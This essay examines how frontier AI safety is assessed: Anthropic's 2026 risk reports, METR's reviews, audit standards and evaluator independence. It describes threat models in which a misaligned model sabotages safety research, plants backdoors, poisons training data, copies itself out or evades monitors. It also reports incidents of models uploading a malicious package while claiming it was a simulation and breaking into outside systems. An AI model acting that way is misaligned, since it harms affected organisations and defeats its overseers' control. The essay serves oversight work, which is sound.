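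*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of argument that safety cases for the most capable models typically use. Developers can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment). Inability arguments stop being valid as models improve, control arguments fail if a safeguard is switched off, and alignment arguments rely heavily on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

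A risk report has the same parts as a safety case, but it estimates how much risk there is instead of defending the claim that a system is safe enough, so it could in principle conclude that there is too much. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated this kind of risk "very low" in February 2026. In April, when it assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the rating but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low".

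### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It addresses three threats: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most developed argument, which mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

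Misalignment broadly means that an AI system acts on aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend and would object to. Anthropic uses a narrower definition, which applies to a particular computation in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The definition therefore covers hidden scheming even if the output looks harmless, but excludes honest mistakes.

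That exclusion affects how incidents are classified. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real repository while writing that everything was a simulation. The upload could have been an honest mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the group of incidents that includes this one partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and it calls the last two alignment issues. If Anthropic had blamed only the faulty configuration, the incidents would not have counted in an estimate of misalignment risk.

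The report considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it might hold back effort on safety research, plant backdoors in code for later models to use, poison their training data, or copy itself out of the company's control. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it according to two distinctions. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. It is pervasive if it occurs across such a broad range of inputs that it ought to show up in training or testing, and context-dependent if its triggers are narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is

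probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic puts no numbers into this formula. It uses verbal ratings, which it supports with eight numbered claims. Five of them fill in the formula:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
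| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threat well enough, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against their overseers without leaving signs. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, the evidence is that in tests the models do poorly at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is true, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong. If it is false,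 a model could both hide its misalignment from testers and evade the safeguards, so two of the factors in the formula would rise together. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

For Claim 3, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". Weaker pieces of evidence can add up in this way if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces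 reduce that chance to about 0.3%. But if a model that could hide its aims would make all four misleading in the same way, they count as little more than one piece, and the chance falls only to about 8%.

Claim 5 rests partly on Anthropic's expectation that it would catch a misaligned model at least once, because the model would probably have to try something harmful, or at least think about it, many times before it succeeded. Even a poor monitor can be enough. If it detects one attempt in five, and attempts are independent, it has about a 99% chance of detecting at least one of twenty. But it will detect none if the model makes all twenty somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic failed to notice its own models breaking into other organisations' systems until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

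He also rejects Claim 7. He argues that showing a company has dealt with eight threats it thought of in advance is little evidence of how it would deal with one it didn't think of. His example is the OpenAI incident that spread to Hugging Face, where he thinks most of the harm was a by-product of models pursuing a task. A list of threats that covers only deliberate wrongdoing may leave out that kind of harm.

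Anthropic lists four limitations of its own. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Dangerous abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four concern things Anthropic's tests might miss, so more testing of the same kind would do little to resolve them.

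According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that its claims about the covered risk supported a rating of "very low", but changed the rating to "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. He agrees with the result and points out that Claim 8 would have required it anyway. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", the total risk can't be "very low", because a total is at least as large as each of its parts.

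The ratings are only words, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the risk doubled, rose a hundredfold, or stayed the same while the company's confidence changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

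### Whether a safeguard works and whether it is switched on

Auditors examining a company's internal controls check whether each control would prevent or catch the problem if it operated as intended, and whether it did operate that way throughout the period under review. A locked medicine cabinet, for example, is a well-designed control, but an inspector also has to find out whether anyone left the key in the lock. A type 1 report on a service company's controls covers their design on a given date, while a type 2 report also covers their operation over several months.

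Much of what developers publish about safeguards concerns design. A developer might report, for example, that a classifier (a program that sorts exchanges into harmless and dangerous ones) blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests. This result shows little about how the classifier operates in actual use. For eleven months, a wrong setting kept classifiers of this kind from running on Anthropic's contractor chats, where they were meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A better classifier would not have helped, because the same setting would have kept it from running. The August report disclosed the gap, which The Next Web considered more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, though the rating got most of the press coverage.

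A simple daily test of operation would have revealed the gap on the first day. In such a test, a program uses each channel by which people reach the model to send a request that the classifier should block, then checks that the classifier blocked it and that the logs recorded the block. These tests are inexpensive to run, but they cover only the channels that someone has listed. If one of 20 listed channels is unprotected and an auditor examines five at random, the auditor has a 75% chance of missing it. If the unprotected channel is the contractors' platform and nobody has listed it, the auditor will miss it even after examining every channel on the list. Financial auditors therefore check that a list is complete before they draw a sample from it.

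Both problems also affected the hacking exercises in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Isolating the exercises from the internet was a sensible control, but it wasn't operating, and Anthropic first searched for incidents using an incomplete list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents to exercises built by the same outside partner.

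### True conclusions and assured conclusions

METR, which had also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot, examined a section of its next report in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. The section argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's reasoning was that the model couldn't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not automate AI research, and was therefore unlikely to automate dangerous research in other fields. Since the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, the first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found these faults in the survey:

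- The most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%.
- Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for people whose answers implied less risk.
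- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
- The survey's title and opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen is a small number, and people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

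METR considered the follow-up messages, the wording and the sample size minor faults, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It was more concerned about the 50% option. If all sixteen employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the survey results would have been the same.

The argument also had gaps that no survey could fill. METR thought a model could create the same dangers if it sped up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, an assumption it thought was probably true but unsupported.

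METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown the model's limits, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

So the conclusion was probably true, but Anthropic's report had not assured it. This matters to anyone who has to act before other evidence arrives. A reader in February had the survey but not the months of public use that later reassured METR. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, so public use will never provide that evidence for it. A developer that reaches the right answer by a weak method may also use that method again, when the right answer may be different.

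In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers did not test the models or inspect the monitoring systems for the review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

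Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

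In safety case terms, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted an inability argument but doubted the control and alignment arguments. Anthropic's formula has room for all three, but only the inability argument gets weaker just because the company builds more capable models. If a more capable model arrives next year, a "low" risk rating will have to rest on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing. In its later and much deeper *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found the risk low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

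### What twelve companies had promised

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than the law or its customers require, so it also exposes more to criticism. To see what the whole industry had committed to, Stelling and colleagues in December 2025 scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

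The companies did worse on what the researchers call assurance processes, scoring between 0% and 30%. These processes produce positive evidence of safety when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough, and safety cases are one example. Few companies had arranged internal checks of their work, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and "low" and "very low" have the same problem.

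Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure written commitments, so a company that does careful work without promising it would score badly, and one that breaks its promises could score well. The scoring also involved judgement, and it compares a young industry with older ones that have had decades to learn from their accidents. But the gap between 18% and 54% is hard to attribute to immature science, because every practice counted in the 54% was already in at least one company's policy.

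Anthropic has changed its policy since Stelling and colleagues collected their evidence. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, introduced the regular risk reports. But according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company therefore now publishes more evidence but promises less about what it will do if that evidence is weak. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed commitments weakening elsewhere without a clear explanation, and recommended that companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

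### Does the person who decides understand the case?

A manager can approve a 186-page report without following its argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this danger has grown. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that the engineers who wrote it understood their system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Now companies work under great time pressure, and an AI system can produce a coherent case that no person has thought through.

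They propose two documents in a provisional method published in August 2026. The first, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has to show that the argument is coherent, is tied to facts, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. It also has to list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. The benefits agency would need to say, for example, why treating an AI agent's errors as independent was close enough when it estimated how often long tasks succeed.

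In the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker makes a small safety case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the choice to frame the decision that way. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether that matters.

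At the benefits agency, an examiner might ask the director to predict what the assistant will tell claimants the day after a payment rate changes. The answer depends on when the contractor last copied the website. A director who understands the system will ask for that date, while one who has only read that the assistant "uses official guidance" will say that it gives the new rate.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases, playing the roles themselves. In the first, a fictional robot maker was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The second was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. The researchers were able to apply the method to both, and looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve the design of the system as well as the paperwork.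 They devised tests for a decision-maker, but nobody took them, so the trial doesn't show whether a busy executive would complete them or whether those who pass make better decisions.

The exercise showed a practical obstacle for organisations like the benefits agency. A safety case for the model inside their system would help them argue that the whole system is safe, but frontier developers don't currently provide one.

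### When the system under assessment helps to write the evidence

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude also helps search transcripts and monitor other copies of itself. But two of the report's eight pathways involve a model undermining safety research, either by sabotaging it or by quietly putting in less effort. If either were happening, some of the report's evidence would come from the model responsible. Barrett and colleagues likewise identify attacks on the assurance process as a possible route to harm.

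Such evidence can still be useful. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's review raised a concern, which he shares, that training may have fitted the models too closely to the tests Anthropic uses to judge them. People can investigate a specific criticism like this whoever makes it, just as they can accept a proof that a separate program has checked without trusting the model that wrote it. The absence of further criticism is much harder to interpret, because Claude might have had nothing more to say or might be misaligned and have chosen to withhold it.

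An assessor can sort the evidence by whether a misaligned model could have produced it. Access logs are fairly safe if a conventional program writes them and the model can't alter them. The model's summary of its own conduct is not safe, and neither is a finding of "no problems" by another copy of the model. If a developer has no practical alternative to using the model, as when reviewing millions of transcripts, it can at least keep the originals and have people or another company's model recheck a random sample. The developer should also say which parts of its report came from the model, so that readers can discount them.

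### The case for letting developers assess themselves

An outside assessor usually learns about a training mistake only if the developer admits it. Mowshowitz lists several mistakes admitted in the August report that few outsiders could have discovered. Anthropic had let its training process grade the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thoughts. It had also trained on misaligned behaviour while producing a real model, and had run agents without monitoring or restrictions although they had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because of how much they reveal.

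Developers can also assess their own systems faster than outside reviewers can. METR began its review of the February report on 6 March and delivered its final versions to Anthropic on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic had already assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model to which the review didn't apply. The most dangerous decisions may come even earlier, when a company first lets its own staff use a new model, and at that point often only the company can assess it.

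Developers also have reason to assess their own systems because they are responsible for them. They can retrain the model, fix a setting or cancel a release, and an outside assessor can't. If outsiders took over the whole job, staff who know where the problems lie might come to treat safety as a matter of satisfying the assessor. Amodei's wider defence of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz prints in full, is that a company at the frontier can raise the standard for its rivals by showing them that responsible development is possible. For that to happen, the company has to publish work that others can copy.

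A developer that assesses itself is both the responsible party and the practitioner, and it usually writes the criteria too. It earns money if the answer is favourable and falls behind its competitors if it delays. Anthropic's August report changed the company's thresholds for both automated research and biological weapons. In his commentary on the report, Mowshowitz calls the change to the automated research threshold fine and does not accuse the company of bad faith, but he expects any frontier developer to adjust a threshold that its model technically crosses in a seemingly harmless way. Investors would be uneasy if a company rewrote its accounting standards in the same document as its accounts, even if each change was sensible.

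The conflict can also affect how a company describes its failures. Calvin also criticized a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed Claude's break-ins on the faulty configuration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The company's own later analysis identified two alignment issues that the letter had left out, and these reflected worse on its product than the faulty configuration did.

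Independent review within a company reduces the problem but does not remove it. Anthropic gives an internal stress-testing team the text that it redacts from public reports, and two employees reviewed the 2025 pilot, which they had not written. Such reviewers know a great deal and can see almost everything, but they still work for the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission, can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

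## Independence and access: what outside assessors need

An outside assessor needs both independence from the developer and access to its systems, but many assessors have plenty of one and very little of the other. Anthropic's internal reviewers, for example, see almost everything but work for the company. A university researcher who pays to use Claude is independent of Anthropic but sees only what any customer sees.

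Independence depends partly on money, because an assessor who relies on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. It also depends on the assessor's staff's ties to the developer, such as friendships, marriages, shareholdings and hopes of a future job. Independent assessors can publish their findings without the developer's permission. They also have some protection from dismissal, since a developer that can end the arrangement at will can punish an unwelcome report.

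Access comes in several kinds, which help an assessor find different things:

- queries to the model show how it responds, but not whether it would respond the same way if it didn't recognise the test;
- access to the model's internals lets an assessor weaken its signals of being tested, or estimate the rate of failures too rare to sample;
- documents such as incident logs and training records show what the company did, including mistakes that left no trace in the model's answers;
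- conversations with staff reveal which documents to ask for, and what nobody wrote down;
- a continuing presence lets an assessor watch people make decisions, and notice changes that put last month's findings out of date.

Suppose a charity for claimants tests the benefits assistant by typing a thousand invented questions into the agency's website. The charity doesn't depend on the contractor and can publish whatever it finds, but it has no way to learn that the contractor copies the agency's guidance only once a week. A consultant hired by the contractor could learn that in an afternoon, but the contractor could then withhold the report and hire someone else next year.

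Access can also reduce independence. A developer that shares its training records with an assessor will probably want a confidentiality agreement and some control over what the assessor publishes, so greater access may leave assessors less free to report what they find.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI use only public information and public products. When developers offer more access, they typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They can also refuse requests, even from respected institutions. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

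### Four levels of assurance

Outside assessments vary widely in depth, so readers need a way to tell a quick look from a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can provide. Auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but take less for granted and examine more of the company at the higher levels.

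| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can establish | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A more rounded view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
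| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Greater confidence, though without fully ruling out deception | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything material | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

AAL-1 matches the best practice that Brundage and colleagues found in the industry, so a developer that meets it is doing well by current standards but still asks the public to take a lot on trust.

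The top level is so demanding because the auditor has to rule out deception as well as check for errors. If the benefits contractor gives her a month of logs, she has to establish that nobody deleted the worst entries, perhaps by having the system send a copy of each entry straight to a computer that the contractor can't alter. At a frontier developer, she might need to establish that the company isn't training an undisclosed model, which would mean accounting for what a very large number of computers are doing.

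How long an audit lasts matters as well as how deep it goes. Assessors who visit for three weeks can test a safeguard, but they can't tell whether the company keeps it running after they leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous assurance alongside periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance. Each finding would lapse automatically if one of its stated assumptions stopped being true.

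The levels grade only the depth of an audit, so readers still have to check separately who paid for it. To protect independence, the paper recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if developers bought or invited more assessment. But the levels would also make shallow work by those organisations easier to spot.

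### Why audit the whole company?

An assessor could test every model a developer releases and still miss the main dangers. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means judging the whole from an insufficient part. They say that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

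Anthropic's recent history supports giving outside assessors access to a company's operations and internal models as well as its released products. A setting turned off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on contractor chats, and nobody could have found this operational fault by testing the model. An audit limited to released products would also leave out Anthropic's internal Model 2. Nor can testing a model show whether a criminal could steal it, because that depends on the company's locks, passwords and staff.

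The paper's proposed scope is therefore very wide, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. No single audit has to cover everything as long as the audits together do, so somebody has to keep track of the gaps. The breadth also makes it harder for assessors to be consistent. Two testers who run the same questions on the same model should get similar scores, but they may disagree about whether the developer's managers take safety seriously. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, which seems especially likely when a small team has a very long list of topics.

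### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions that shape them and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

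METR's team received access to Anthropic's internal tools in October. Its six members got company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to those tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can therefore publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, but it may have to omit the evidence that would persuade readers.

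The other main partner is Accenture, a consulting company. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. METR, by comparison, announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear whether Accenture meets the spirit of these criteria. In December 2025 the two companies agreed to invest jointly in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design products for Accenture's clients. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not be financially dependent in a strict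 sense, but it would lose business if its evaluators found that its clients shouldn't use Claude. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators gain little from access if they don't know which questions to ask.

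### Is METR a real check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published METR's terms of access, but most of its objections still apply.

The most serious concern is staff ties. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. The six people inside Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and there are other frontier developers to watch.

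Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts tokens, which are worth money because developers sell them. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

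The remaining objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor because the supervisor works for the government.

METR can answer the objection about money by pointing out that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. It needs tokens to test Anthropic's models, so those are hardly a favour, but tokens for its general research and engineering are more like a gift. METR could greatly weaken the objection by publishing how many tokens it receives for each purpose.

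The best reply to concerns about staff ties is METR's record of publicly criticising Anthropic's reasoning, which it did in some detail three times in 2026. A sceptic could answer that all three reviews still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Both a captured evaluator and an honest one would write that if the risk was low, so the record can't settle the matter. More money and staff wouldn't settle it either, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often worked together. Accenture, which may have fewer personal ties to Anthropic, does more business with it.

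The strongest objection seems to be that the developer can remove the evaluator. Expelling METR would hurt Anthropic's reputation, since journalists would notice and assume the worst. But METR has reason to be cautious even if nobody threatens it. Suppose an evaluator thinks each harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing access. By that estimate, it has only about a one-in-three chance of still having access after five such reports (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It may then soften a report now so that it can see more later, and it may sincerely believe this serves the public. Giving the evaluator a long fixed term, or having someone other than the developer choose it, would remove much of the temptation.

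Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. The public would have to trust that METR wasn't lying about what it saw, but not that it had made the right call on every difficult question. METR's friendships would matter less, because readers could see when a conclusion was more lenient than the evidence supported.

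Cotra also doubts that the field is ready for auditing. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and methods for measuring that risk are not settled. She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence. In accountants' terms, she is saying that the criteria don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define some criteria themselves, which gets the work started but makes the result depend more on the auditor's judgement.

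### What METR found

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

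METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

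When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the causes simply add up, a doubled pace would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

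Some of the acceleration in AI progress would have been hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Data on Anthropic's internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

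Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public August risk report stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

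The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the figure was comfortably below two. Only someone with both versions could have corrected that impression. METR's companion review of the risk report added the criticism that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish both criticisms, which is evidence against the suspicion that it redacts text to avoid embarrassment.

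Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, which is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, but they can't see much of the evidence that most informed METR's conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's finding that no bottleneck is likely to prevent further acceleration. He thinks METR is implying that the private evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the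 redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

This ambiguity makes the secrecy a bigger problem than in a financial audit. Shareholders never see the invoices their auditor inspected, but the auditor applied published standards to them, and another auditor would probably have reached the same opinion. Two competent evaluators could read METR's redacted evidence and disagree. The assessment falls well short of Cotra's standard of letting readers judge for themselves, even though METR was open about what was missing.

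The work used private data and interviews, and in that respect it resembles AAL-2 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues. But it addressed only one question, so it can't support broader conclusions about the company.

### Can staff speak freely?

Fifteen interviews are useful only if the interviewees feel able to answer honestly. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

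OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It gave no further details.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' open letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term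 interests. The researchers wrote in the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an assessor in good faith. But if other employees think a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, the cautious ones will say less to METR, whatever OpenAI's real reason was.

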